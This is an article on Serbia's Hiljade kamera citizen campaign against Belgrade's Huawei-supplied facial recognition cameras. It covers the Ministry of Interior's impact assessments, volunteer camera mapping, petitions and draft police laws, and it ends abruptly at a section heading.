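# Hiljade kamera (Thousands of Cameras): the Belgrade campaign against biometric mass surveillance

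## The police camera project that the campaign answered

Hiljade kamera (Serbian for "thousands of cameras") is a citizen initiative in Serbia that opposes biometric mass surveillance. Such surveillance uses bodily features such as the face to identify or track everyone who passes in public, not only suspects. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation active in Belgrade since 2012, leads the initiative. Statewatch (2020), a British civil liberties monitor, described its members as concerned citizens, experts and digital rights organisations. In May 2020 the initiative opened a website with a map of surveillance cameras in Belgrade, and it later demanded a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

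The initiative began in response to a project by Serbia's Ministry of Interior (the Ministry), which runs the police, to install cameras and analysis software from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Huawei sells the package to governments under the name Safe City. The public learned of the project's scale in early 2019, when officials announced a thousand cameras that could recognise faces and number plates.

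### How a smart camera differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary surveillance camera sends pictures to a screen and a recorder, and somebody has to watch them. A smart camera films at a resolution high enough for software to analyse the pictures as well. Facial recognition software first searches each frame for faces. This step, called face detection, establishes that a face is present but not whose it is. The software then turns the face into a string of numbers and compares them with numbers derived from photographs in a database, such as a list of wanted people. If the two sets are similar enough, the system alerts an officer.

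Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be for the system to report a match. A stricter setting reduces false matches but misses more wanted people. If a system wrongly matches one face in a thousand and watches a square that 50,000 people cross in a day, officers will receive about 50 alerts about innocent people, even if nobody on the watchlist comes near. The Belgrade researcher Nevena Ružić (2024), in *Технологија препознавања лица и права и слободе лица*, illustrates the danger with the case of Robert Williams, an American whose wrongful arrest after a software match became public in June 2020.

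Legally, a photograph or video of a person is personal data, but as Ružić explains, it becomes biometric data only when someone processes it in a way that can single that person out. The police can do this live, or later with stored footage. A passer-by cannot tell from looking at a camera whether the police are doing this, and much of the argument between SHARE and the Ministry was about that question.

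### From a memorandum to a thousand cameras

Most of the early dates come from the Ministry's replies, which appear in SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*. Serbia and China signed an agreement on economic and technical cooperation in 2009. In 2011 the Ministry began talks with Huawei about a project called "Safe Society", and in 2014 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on the steps towards it. A strategic partnership agreement followed in 2017, covering a 4G radio network for the police and "safe city" systems. The Ministry took on the costs and the procurement through a capital project called "Video surveillance in traffic – phase II".

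Officials' public statements were less consistent. In September 2017 the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, said on television that the police would introduce technology to recognise faces and number plates. The Ministry then denied this and, according to Ružić, said that the cameras had no such capability and that the police had installed no new equipment since 2011. In January 2019 Stefanović announced that Belgrade would get 1,000 new cameras at 800 locations within two years, with software to recognise faces and plates. In February the police director, Vladimir Rebić, said on state television that face recognition was in its final stage of preparation and that the police had chosen the sites after a broad analysis of crime in the city. In July Stefanović raised the number of cameras to 2,000.

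They argued that the cameras would improve public safety. Stefanović expected less crime of every kind, from pickpocketing to the most serious offences, and Rebić said that cameras work wonders. Neither said what the system had cost. Two years later, *What's Next for Huawei's Safe City Project in Belgrade?* (University of Lodz, 2021) noted that the contract was still undisclosed, so outsiders could not tell how many cameras Serbia had bought.

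### The refused request and the vanished case study

SHARE began by filing freedom of information requests in February 2019 for the camera locations, the crime analysis behind them, the procurement documents and any assessment of the effect on personal data. The Ministry answered on 7 March and classed all the procurement documents as confidential. It said that no document contained the locations or the analysis, and Serbian law gives access only to recorded information. The new law that required a data protection assessment did not yet apply.

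The answer about the analysis is hard to reconcile with what Rebić had said on television a month earlier. Either the police director had described research that nobody had written down, or the Ministry was withholding it. Civil society groups then asked for the memorandum and the partnership agreement, which they knew of only from the Ministry's replies, and for documents the Ministry had signed with China's Ministry of Public Security. The Ministry refused again, saying the requests lacked "precise descriptions" of the information.

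Huawei had been more forthcoming, publishing a case study of the Belgrade project on its website. SHARE Foundation found it and summarised it on 29 March in *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). Huawei wrote that it had started with nine test cameras at five places, including the Ministry's headquarters, a sports arena and a shopping centre, and that the trial had successfully covered face recognition and behaviour analysis. It said it had then installed 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 key locations, with storage for up to a year. Huawei traced the cooperation to a fatal car accident in 2015. By its account, the suspect had fled to China, where police caught him three days after receiving his photograph from Belgrade.

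By 9:30 the next morning the page was gone from Huawei's website, though an archived copy survives. The case study was sales material, and it gave no verifiable evidence for its claim that the cameras had already helped to solve many crimes. Its hardware figures could be checked against those of the Ministry, which six months later reported 106 cameras at 61 sites.

### The first impact assessment

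In the meantime the law had changed. Parliament had passed a new Law on Personal Data Protection in November 2018, modelled closely on European Union rules, and it applied from late August 2019. Under its Article 54, as Zlatko Petrović (2024), in *Видео-надзор и заштита података о личности у Републици Србији*, sets out, anyone who plans large-scale systematic monitoring of public areas must first write a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA). For the police this has four compulsory parts:

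- a comprehensive description of the planned processing
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned against those risks
- the technical, organisational and staffing measures that protect the data.

The authority must then ask for an opinion from the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection, an independent official who oversees freedom of information and privacy. *Odluka o listi vrsta radnji* (2019), the Commissioner's decision of June that year, specifies that the request must come before any processing starts. Under a separate rule, police processing is lawful only if it is necessary and a statute names at least the aims of the processing, the data and the purposes, so even a well-written DPIA cannot make up for a missing statute.

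The Ministry sent its DPIA to the Commissioner on 23 September 2019. SHARE, Partners for Democratic Change Serbia (Partners Serbia) and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, a think tank, obtained a copy. Their joint reply, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019), credits the Ministry with acting quickly but praises little else.

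The three organisations had trouble working out what the Ministry was assessing. It described the 106 cameras already in place and a second phase that would add more than 800 locations over three years and automatic face recognition, but never made clear whether the assessment covered both phases. It did not specify when officers would use face recognition, whose faces would be in the database or how long the results would be kept. The Ministry said the first-phase software could count people, send alerts when someone enters a marked zone, and search by type of object, colour and direction of movement. The organisations imagined such software being used, without face recognition, to find every clip from the past seven days of people wearing a particular symbol in the central municipality of Stari Grad.

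The organisations judged the treatment of risk the weakest part. The Ministry had argued that police filming in public is a legitimate activity and so cannot infringe anyone's rights, and it named only one risk, the "human factor". The organisations replied that the law requires a data protection impact assessment precisely when a high risk to rights is likely, and they pointed to risks to privacy, free expression, peaceful protest and protection from discrimination. Footage from far simpler police equipment had already been abused in Belgrade in 2011, when a recording of a couple having sex on a car near the city's main arena leaked onto the internet. The Ministry had identified no substantial risks, so it had planned no measures against any. The organisations rated technical security highest, as the system had an isolated network, no internet connection and a log of every user's activity,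 but the Ministry gave no details of protection at three police stations that also received live pictures.

The Ministry had some legal support for its position. Serbia's law on police records mentions equipment for "recognition and identification of persons" and allows the use of recordings to find offenders and missing people by their facial biometric data. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy and its partners answered that the same law defines video surveillance only as monitoring, recording and transmitting pictures. No provision specified which biometric data the police could collect, from whom or by what means, so the requirement of a clear statute remained unmet. The critics' reading seems better, because a passing mention of a purpose is weak authority for scanning every face in a street. The Commissioner also found the legal basis lacking.

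The organisations were less critical of the claims about crime prevention. They cited a 2019 review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues of 76 evaluations of surveillance cameras, which found the clearest reductions in crime in car parks and no significant fall in violent crime. On that evidence, they called the minister partly right and the police director wrong. They objected that the Ministry had offered no Serbian crime figures to show why Belgrade needed this system, or why fewer cameras without face recognition would not be enough.

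The Commissioner's opinion, dated 12 November 2019, reached a similar conclusion, although the three organisations had not seen it when they wrote theirs. According to Ružić, the Commissioner objected that the Ministry had not specified which surveillance system or systems it meant, their legal basis and purpose, or whether they covered Belgrade or all of Serbia. The Ministry had also confused a source of risk, human error, with the risk itself, and had not estimated the likelihood or severity of harm. SHARE Foundation took the opinion as confirmation and, in *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*, called for a public debate and a halt to further installation.

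### The second attempt

The Ministry sent the Commissioner a revised DPIA in April 2020, while Serbia was under a state of emergency because of the coronavirus pandemic. SHARE staff described it a year later in *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a study for the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The police now planned to have 8,100 cameras. That figure included cameras on poles, uniforms and vehicles, as well as handheld devices on the police radio network, so it is not directly comparable with the 1,000 or 2,000 street cameras that the minister had announced.

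The Ministry also disclosed that it intended to run face detection on everyone who walked through a covered area, whether or not they were suspected of anything, and to use the system for "profiling", a term it did not explain. Face detection does not identify people by itself, but it makes comparison with a database possible. The Ministry also planned to share data with loosely defined "authorised recipients" and to use face recognition to protect people's life and health, wording that SHARE's staff thought broad enough to permit almost anything.

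The Commissioner rejected this version too. The Ministry had still not delivered the required project documents, and no law allowed it to process biometric data from cameras in public places. Better drafting could have fixed the first problem, but only parliament could provide the missing legal basis, which led to the Ministry's later attempts to change the police law.

### "Not in use"

The Ministry maintained throughout that, whatever the cameras could do, the police were using them as ordinary video surveillance. On 10 May 2021 the Ministry official Slobodan Nedeljković told a parliamentary hearing that the face recognition system was not then in use, partly because the Commissioner had found no legal basis for processing biometric data. Two months later the authorities repeated to Euronews (2021) that no such software was active and that the cameras were used to control traffic and help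 fight crime in the usual ways.

The evidence up to then mostly supports the official claim that the technology was not in use. The Commissioner found it not in use during an inspection in March 2019, and SHARE's own staff wrote for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that the cameras appeared to be used mainly for traditional surveillance. But in 2017 the Ministry had denied that the cameras had the capability at all, and by 2021 it was conceding that the system existed and saying that it was switched off. SHARE worried that it could be switched on. Andrej Petrovski, its head of technology, told Euronews that the cameras could recognise faces, objects and number plates, and that the police could store the results and cross-reference them with other databases. People in the street could not check whether that had begun.

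New cameras went up across Belgrade through the winter of 2019 and the following spring, despite the legal process and the Commissioner's first opinion. Fines under the data protection law reach only 2 million dinars (about €17,000), which is little deterrent to a ministry equipping a whole city. SHARE had requested documents and been refused. It had also contested the DPIA, and the Commissioner had agreed with it, but the installation continued. In SHARE Foundation's *hiljade.kamera.rs*, written for the website's launch in May 2020, Bojan Perkov, a policy researcher at the foundation, argued that with no public debate and no transparency, "the only remaining option is a social response". The volunteers first set out to find where the cameras were, which the Ministry had declined to say in March 2019.

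## How citizens mapped the cameras and what the map showed

In the spring of 2020, people connected to SHARE Foundation began photographing the new cameras on Belgrade's streets and posting the pictures on Twitter under #hiljadekamera. By the time the website opened in May, they were encouraging others to do the same, according to SHARE. They wanted citizen-led transparency and accountability from officials for the cameras they had installed.

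The volunteers had reason to expect many cameras. The previous October, the Italian news agency ANSA (2019) had run an Associated Press report that hundreds had appeared in Belgrade, making some protesters hesitate to join anti-government demonstrations. Only a few weeks earlier, the Ministry had told the Commissioner about 106 cameras. "Hundreds" was a reporter's impression, and the volunteers set out to count the cameras themselves.

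### From a photograph to a point on the map

Volunteers first had to distinguish police smart cameras from everything else on the city's poles, which was not always easy. *Important! Locations of Traffic Cameras on the Streets of Belgrade (MAP)*, by the Serbian map service PlanPlus, uses pins of different colours for cameras that catch drivers speeding, running red lights or using the bus lane, and for older traffic surveillance cameras. It uses black pins for new cameras whose function PlanPlus could not establish.

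SHARE's accounts of the project do not list the features that volunteers looked for. The installation work attracted attention, though. In May 2020, a member of the Belgrade construction forum Beobuild wrote in the thread *Kamere* about watching workers run fibre-optic cable to cabinets of electronics for the new cameras. Another member complained of trenches across the pavement near the New Belgrade municipal building.

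The volunteer then photographed the camera and recorded where it stood. Andrej Petrovski of SHARE told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in late 2022 that the organisation had asked residents to upload images and geotags (map coordinates) to a database. A second person can judge from the photograph whether the device is the right type, and the coordinates place it on the map and help reveal duplicates.

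SHARE also organised a "hunt for cameras", calling on people to map the smart cameras in their own neighbourhoods. It describes the hunt in EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*. (EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a Brussels-based network to which SHARE belongs.) Residents are well suited to mapping cameras because they pass the same junctions every day and notice a new pole. But coverage depends on where the volunteers live and walk, so an area that is empty on the map may still have cameras.

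Biometric Update's *Amnesty International logging every CCTV camera in NYC* describes how Amnesty International had volunteers look for cameras in Google's street pictures of New York. This method would have been of little use in Belgrade, where many of the cameras had gone up only months before, so people had to go out and look for them in person.

SHARE checked the sightings before counting them, but its method is undocumented. Its director, Krivokapić, writes in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* (2022) that the map showed "verified camera locations and their technical features", and SHARE had also called its data verified two years earlier. SHARE does not explain in either place who did the checking, whether a second person visited each site, or how the team dealt with duplicates and dismantled cameras, so nobody can estimate the error rate of the totals. But every entry referred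 to a public place, so a journalist or police officer who doubted one could go and look.

Tweets appear in chronological order, which makes them hard to use as a guide to a city. SHARE therefore held a datathon, an event where participants work intensively on a set of data, and used it to combine the material into a single platform for the initiative. SHARE's accounts of the event don't include a date or a list of participants. It later called the datathon a milestone that enabled it to keep up its opposition.

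The website hiljade.kamera.rs showed the camera locations on an interactive map. Visitors could also read about their rights and the legal and technical aspects of facial recognition, and sign up for the initiative's activities. Activists stuck QR codes linking to the site on camera poles, so that passers-by could find out about the cameras above them. Krivokapić admits that pandemic restrictions made it hard to tell how many people the message was reaching. The number of contributors is also unknown. *Beyond the Face* (Perkov, Adamović and colleagues, 2023), SHARE's book on biometric surveillance, thanks them all but does not give a number.

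### The citizens' counts

SHARE gave its first detailed total on 27 July 2020, in EDRi's *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020). By then the initiative had collected data on 689 cameras. SHARE said this was twice the number on the official police list, with the largest discrepancies in the municipalities of Novi Beograd (New Belgrade), Zvezdara and Stari Grad (the old centre). That autumn a SHARE employee, writing for the online forum about:intel, gave the number of mapped locations only as "hundreds".

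When the initiative launched a petition in November, BIZLife's *More than 1,000 cameras in Belgrade, petition against biometric surveillance launched* quoted it as having listed 1,001 cameras at 469 locations. By 20 March 2021 the map had 1,055 cameras at 473 locations, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s civil society resistance against mass surveillance*. Activists told the Euronews reporter Gomez, in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?*, that they had located at least 1,200 cameras.

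Volunteers added 312 cameras between July and November 2020, but only 54 in the following four months. The number of locations rose by just four over that winter, so most of the new entries were probably cameras at places already on the map. Additions may have slowed because volunteers had already found most of the cameras, or because fewer people went out in the cold. The rise to 1,200 cameras could equally reflect new installations or renewed searching.

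The latest available total is from late 2022, when Petrovski told RFE/RL that the project had mapped some 2,000 cameras. This figure covers all of Serbia, with most of the cameras in Belgrade, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier totals. It was probably also incomplete, since RFE/RL (2022) reported that the government had already deployed thousands of cameras across the country by that November.

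People outside the initiative also counted cameras. In *Traffic Camera Locations in Pančevo (MAP)*, written for PlanPlus, Igračev (2021) reported that more than 1,500 cameras had been recorded in Belgrade since late 2018. That is about 50% more than SHARE's total at the time, but Igračev included mobile cameras and was writing about traffic surveillance in general, so both figures can be right.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the map. In July 2026, SHARE Foundation's page on the initiative, *Thousands of Cameras*, had no camera total or date of last update. In European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation*, Martinović, a lawyer at SHARE, says the campaign "never stopped", but she is talking about legal work, advocacy and mobilising people and does not mention upkeep of the map. It is safest to treat the counts as a record of 2020 to 2022.

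### The map against the official figures

Serbia's Ministry of Interior later published some of the camera locations that it had declined to give SHARE in 2019. A saved page from its website has a menu link to "Locations of the Ministry's cameras in Belgrade", and in March 2021 the Heinrich Böll Foundation found 243 locations there. The petitioners complained that the full list was still unpublished.

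Many accounts of the campaign use "cameras" and "locations" interchangeably. One location can have several cameras, so an official count of cameras should be compared with a citizen count of cameras, and likewise for locations.

| Official figure | Citizens' map, 20 March 2021 | Map relative to official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 243 locations on the Ministry's website, March 2021 | 473 locations | 1.9 times as many |
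| 800 locations in the January 2019 plan | 473 locations | 59% |
| 1,000 cameras in the January 2019 plan | 1,055 cameras | 106% |
| 2,000 cameras in the July 2019 plan | 1,055 cameras | 53% |

The police had already passed the minister's first target for cameras but had covered a little under three-fifths of the target for locations. The volunteers were finding about 2.2 cameras per location, while the minister's plan implied 1.25. Dividing the citizens' 1,055 cameras by the Ministry's 243 locations gives a ratio of more than four, but that ratio is meaningless because the two figures come from different counts.

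In July 2020 SHARE claimed to have found twice as many cameras as the police had listed, but this is harder to assess because SHARE did not give the official number. The comparison of March 2021 is firmer. The citizens' map had at least 230 locations that were not among the Ministry's 243, and more if it lacked any of the official ones. Volunteers' mistakes could explain the gap only if nearly half of the mapped locations were wrong.

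A more serious possibility is that the police counted a large junction as one location, while volunteers entered each pole separately. If this happened everywhere, it would produce a ratio of about two even if the official list were complete. SHARE's findings count somewhat against this, because a difference in counting should show up fairly evenly across the city. SHARE found the discrepancies concentrated in Novi Beograd, Zvezdara and Stari Grad, though it noted some elsewhere too. It is more likely that the official list was incomplete.

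The map does not show why the list was incomplete. The Ministry may have wanted to keep some locations secret. It was also installing cameras throughout this period, so its staff may have failed to update the page.

### What a map of cameras can prove

A photograph is good evidence that a camera stands in a certain place, but it can't show whether facial recognition software is running. Huawei's deleted case study, which a member of the Beobuild forum reposted in the thread *Kamere*, describes a central "Video Content Management" system that works with the cameras to read number plates and detect loitering, abandoned objects and people crossing an invisible line. As noted in another post in the thread, an operator could draw such a line on a screen without anyone in the street seeing a sign of it.

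The police can also search stored footage, so a camera that only records today can supply pictures for a face search next month. Amnesty's volunteers in New York faced the same limit, and Biometric Update noted that their inventory would not show how many cameras performed facial recognition.

SHARE did not always distinguish smart cameras from facial recognition cameras. In July 2020 it described its 689 entries as "facial recognition cameras", although the volunteers had found only smart cameras. The Heinrich Böll Foundation overstated the map's coverage by saying it marked all of the city's surveillance cameras, which no group of volunteers could guarantee.

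Errors could have made the totals too high or too low. Volunteers may have mistaken an ordinary traffic camera for a police smart camera, or left an entry in place after workers had taken a camera down. They will also have missed some cameras, especially on streets where few of them walked. Even a perfect map of fixed cameras would have left out part of the planned system, because the Ministry's second impact assessment also included body-worn and vehicle-mounted cameras.

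Unofficial lists of cameras have since caused confusion in Belgrade. *Istina o "famoznih" 30 SUPERKAMERA, koje snimaju 9 prekršaja* (2026), from the Serbian news site Telegraf, disputes the supposedly exact locations of 30 new traffic cameras. Lists of these locations, unrelated to Hiljade kamera, had spread through the media and social networks that September. The confusion shows why it matters to photograph and check reported cameras, and the new cameras are a reason not to use a 2022 map as a guide to the city in 2026.

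The Ministry could have settled much of this by publishing a complete list. The Commissioner, Milan Marinović, told Gomez that he saw no reason for it to withhold information about its Safe City plans, and that the lack of information was making people suspicious. More and more citizens were contacting his office because they worried about the number of cameras. They also asked whether anyone was processing their personal data, which they could not find out by photographing poles.

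## Demands, petition and partners

When the Hiljade kamera website opened in May 2020, SHARE Foundation wrote that the campaign's members "advocate for the responsible use of surveillance technology". They were not yet asking the government to give up facial recognition. In July they wanted the Ministry to respect the constitution and the law, disclose what it was doing and open a wide public debate, and by November they wanted a ban.

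### How the demand changed

The Ministry could have met the early demands and kept the whole system. It would have had to publish the contracts, the price and the camera locations, write an impact assessment that satisfied the Commissioner, and allow public debate about the result. If parliament had then provided a legal basis, the police could have started using facial recognition and described this as responsible use.

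SHARE's European partners had already gone further in the month the website opened, when EDRi published a paper in which 44 organisations called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in the European Union. A SHARE employee made the same case for Belgrade in about:intel that autumn. In November the initiative launched an online petition, "Ne snimaj mi lice" ("Don't film my face"). According to BIZLife, the petitioners asked the government, parliament and other authorities to ban the use of biometric surveillance technology without delay. They also repeated the demand for full transparency about its purchase, price and use.

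A ban requires far more of a state than openness does. Parliament would have to forbid the police to use technology they had already bought, and a later government would need a new law to allow its use again. The cameras could stay up for ordinary video surveillance.

In September 2021, while the Ministry's draft police law was open for public comment, SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* called on the authorities to declare a moratorium on biometric surveillance without delay. Two days later the minister withdrew the draft, and SHARE Foundation's *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance* repeated the call. A moratorium only suspends the use of a technology, and the government can lift it. The Ministry maintained that it was not using facial recognition, so a moratorium would not have stopped anything it admitted to doing, but it would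 have been a public promise that others could hold the Ministry to.

SHARE pointed out that the United Nations and the European Union had recommended a moratorium, which probably explains why it used that word. In *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2022), SHARE was still "absolutely opposed to any use of biometric surveillance in public spaces", although its staff had by then sat through seven consultation meetings with the Ministry. After the second draft failed that December, SHARE asked for a moratorium again in *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*. It seems to have wanted a ban but thought a moratorium was the most it could get.

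### The argument for a ban

SHARE's staff set out their reasoning most fully in about:intel and in their 2021 study for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. Part of it concerns the legal basis. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Serbia, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and when this is necessary in a democratic society. Serbian data protection law prohibits the processing of biometric data in principle, and the Commissioner had twice faulted the Ministry's legal basis. But this argument would no longer hold once parliament passed a law providing that basis, so a permanent ban needs reasons that would still apply after such a law.

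The surveillance must be necessary, which means that milder measures would not work. A writer for SHARE asked whether scanning faces in the street was really the only way to prevent serious crime. SHARE did not have to prove the cameras useless, because the law requires the authority that wants to process the data to justify doing so.

Even a useful measure can be disproportionate. SHARE's staff argued that processing the face of everybody who walked past was out of all proportion to the aim of finding a handful of wanted people. They drew on two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people whose cases had ended or been dropped, and the Court was "struck by the blanket and indiscriminate nature" of this power. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), people could challenge the interception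 of their calls only if they could prove it had happened, though nobody was obliged to tell them. Pedestrians in Belgrade are in much the same position if they want to know whether a camera has identified them. But neither case was about facial recognition, and the British police had kept their data for years, so a system that deleted unmatched faces within seconds would be easier to defend.

A writer for SHARE asked readers to imagine a government with a biometric database of everyone who had attended anti-government demonstrations, and how that could affect their jobs and families. Some people will stay at home merely because such a database might exist, regardless of how long the police keep the data. During protests across Serbia in July 2020, Amnesty International expressed concern that the police might use Belgrade's cameras to identify protesters.

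SHARE's staff also warned about misidentification. They wrote that developers have trained most recognition software on pictures of white men, and that it discriminates against women and people who are not white. Their examples came from the United States and Britain, so they are limited evidence of how the Huawei software would perform in Belgrade. Error rates are a reason for caution but a weak basis for a permanent ban, because better software could reduce them. Greater accuracy could also make the problem with protests worse, since a system that made no errors could identify every demonstrator.

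SHARE's case for a ban instead of strict rules depends on distrust of the state that would apply the rules. SHARE's writer argued that once a government has such a tool, even a court may be unable to take it away. The writer compared it to the blanket storage of telephone and internet records, which survived in the European Union after two judgments against it by the EU's highest court. In Serbia, camera footage had leaked to pro-government media, and cameras had failed when their pictures might have compromised powerful people. Someone who trusts the Serbian police and courts could accept all of SHARE's other premises and settle for a narrow law with judicial warrants. But SHARE had good reason to withhold that trust, because the Ministry had gone on installing cameras after the Commissioner faulted its impact assessment.

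### The case for facial recognition

As Krivokapić sums it up, the official position was that the system would make people safer and that nobody could abuse it. He cites an October 2019 article in the Belgrade daily *Politika* whose headline said that citizens' privacy would not be endangered.

By December 2022 the Ministry was making a more specific case for the software. SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* analyses the Ministry's new draft, which allowed officers to identify people with the software for two purposes: to find whoever had committed or prepared an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative, and to find missing victims of such offences. The police would keep the facial images for 72 hours. These are real limits, and many people would think finding a missing child is a good reason to search a city's cameras.

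The Professional Association of the Police welcomed the draft. Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*, which drew on *Politika*, reported that the association warned against giving the law "political connotations" and stressed that the European Union had long been debating facial recognition.

SHARE replied that the limits came too late, because they governed whom an officer could search for, and by then the cameras would already have extracted biometric data from everybody in the street without a court order. A 72-hour deadline shortens that intrusion but does not prevent it. SHARE also found it unclear which conditions in the criminal procedure code an officer would have to meet before identifying someone.

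Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy told *Politika* that the law would produce a police force suited to the ruling party rather than to citizens. The association was right that Europe had not settled the matter. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed banning live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for terrorism and other serious crimes. SHARE's staff thought the exceptions too wide, but the proposal made prohibition the default, unlike the Serbian draft, which started from collecting everyone's data.

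Some of these disagreements are about facts that published tests and an independent audit could establish: how often the software makes mistakes on Belgrade's streets, whether officers have ever switched it on, and whether it helps them solve crimes they would not otherwise solve. The Ministry held most of the evidence and released little of it.

SHARE and the police association could agree on every figure and still disagree about how many solved robberies would justify scanning a whole city, or whether people are entitled to be anonymous in a crowd, because no audit could settle those questions. Trust in the police is partly a question of fact, since past leaks are documented, and partly a judgment about how heavily those leaks should count against the police in future.

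### Reaching the public

SHARE concluded that a legal argument would not be enough in a society where privacy is a low priority, and that it had to show how surveillance would affect everyday life. It used film, art, clothing and podcasts, as well as the map.

In July 2020 it released a ten-minute documentary named after the initiative, in Serbian with English subtitles. EDRi reported that digital experts and activists explain the system in the film, alongside the Commissioner's office and Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's policy and campaigns officer. The regulator's presence helped because it meant campaigners were not the only ones raising legal doubts. Jakubowska made a more personal argument, saying that people find it empowering to express themselves differently and that pressure to conform threatens their identity and dignity. Global Voices' *Documentary exposes the threat of facial recognition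 surveillance in Serbia* (2020) quotes her at length. SHARE's accounts of the film give no viewing figures.

The petition collected close to 15,000 signatures in its first few weeks, according to SHARE Foundation's *Request to ban biometric surveillance enters European Parliament procedure*, and had passed 16,800 by March 2021. SHARE acknowledged that the petition had no formal influence on Serbian lawmakers, who could ignore it however many people signed.

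Supporters also gave more than one million dinars (about €9,000) through a crowdfunding campaign, which passed its initial goal in less than a week. Krivokapić says this stunned the team. The campaign also made streetwear with the #hiljadekamera slogan popular. That sum would not fund an organisation for long, and SHARE also depended on grants. Its lawyer Ana Martinović told the European AI & Society Fund that she valued funders who left SHARE free to react quickly, citing the police law as a case where it needed to.

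In autumn 2021 SHARE counted more than 300 news articles about biometric surveillance in Belgrade, published in Serbian and foreign media over "the past couple of years". It did not publish the list or separate favourable articles from critical ones, so the figure measures only the amount of coverage. Some articles were reported from the city. A news feature that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted opens under the dome-shaped cameras on Republic Square, with Krivokapić pointing out that nobody had asked residents whether they wanted them. Others repeated material from campaigners. ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021), for example, used the same quotations as SHARE's statement of the day before.

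Interest extended beyond SHARE's supporters. At a street action by CRTA, a Serbian organisation that promotes democratic accountability, Belgraders sent the Ministry more than 200 requests for information about the cameras. CRTA's *Citizens of Belgrade require from the Ministry of Interior more information* lists their questions, including where the cameras were, what they cost and which method of surveillance had proved useful.

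These numbers don't show what most people in Belgrade thought, because people who sign, donate or queue at a stall have already made up their minds. Only a representative survey could show what the rest thought. SHARE's own writer in about:intel described privacy awareness as very low for most of the population, and blamed the legacy of socialist Yugoslavia, which had put security first.

### Who did what

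Citizens supplied the photographs, signatures and donations. Artists put up installations around the city about surveillance, and volunteers with legal, technical and policy backgrounds worked on the rest. SHARE led the initiative and did much of the legal writing, but others joined it in opposing the Ministry.

Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy wrote the 2019 critique of the impact assessment with SHARE, and both later campaigned under their own names. Partners Serbia's director, Toskić Cvetinović, argued against the second draft law in *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023), which Global Voices republished. She opened with the American privacy scholar Alan Westin's contrast between totalitarian states, which keep their own affairs secret and watch everyone else, and democracies, which do the reverse.

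The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy looked at the cameras as one part of a larger problem with the police. Its *Pushing and Pulling* judged the 2022 draft slightly better than its predecessor but still saw a trend towards more surveillance and tighter limits on basic rights. The Centre also coordinated a working group in the National Convention on the European Union, a civil society forum that follows Serbia's accession process. In that role it led talks with the Ministry about the draft in the first half of 2023, which gave critics access to officials that a petition could not.

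EDRi provided access to Brussels and wrote to the Serbian government about the 2021 draft. SHARE also won the support of Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the European Parliament, who called for the withdrawal of the biometric articles. Martinović thinks the timing helped, since European politicians were already debating the Artificial Intelligence Act and did not need persuading that the subject mattered. Serbia wants to join the EU, so its government has some reason to listen to them.

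The November petition was part of a wider effort. EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) recounts that twelve organisations from the network launched Reclaim Your Face on 12 November 2020, with national campaigns in seven countries including Serbia. The coalition gave SHARE allies and used Belgrade as a vivid example, which it sometimes overstated. At its launch, Reclaim Your Face credited Belgrade's volunteers with a comprehensive mapping of "all live facial recognition cameras", although a SHARE employee had just written that the Ministry had not yet rolled out facial recognition.

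### The European Citizens' Initiative

On 17 February 2021 the coalition opened a second petition, separate from the Serbian one. It was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal procedure under EU law, and only EU citizens could sign it. Most people in Belgrade could not, so SHARE asked its readers with EU passports to sign. The initiative would not have bound the Serbian government even if it had fully succeeded.

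The organisers needed a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven EU countries. Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future* explained that meeting these requirements would oblige the European Commission to respond and lead to a debate in the European Parliament. The Commission would not have had to propose a ban.

Signature collection ended on 1 August 2022 with "almost 80 thousand" signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). That was about 8% of the target, and almost 30,000 of them came from Germany. The organisers said they had refused on principle to use targeted social media advertising, which all six initiatives to reach a million signatures had used. They preferred to judge the effort by its influence on EU politicians, several of whom came to support a ban.

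Relative to population, the Serbian petition drew more than ten times as many signatures as the European one. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in support, because signing a European Citizens' Initiative means completing an official form that national authorities check. But people in Belgrade could see the cameras from their windows, and few of the EU citizens the coalition hoped to reach had anything comparable in their streets.

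## The draft police laws and the use of facial recognition since

Serbia's government twice tried to create the legal basis for police facial recognition that the Commissioner had found missing. Both attempts were part of a Draft Law on Internal Affairs, a long bill meant to replace the Law on Police, and the government abandoned both during public consultation. Reporters have since found that the Ministry and other public bodies were still buying software that can recognise faces.

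### The 2021 draft

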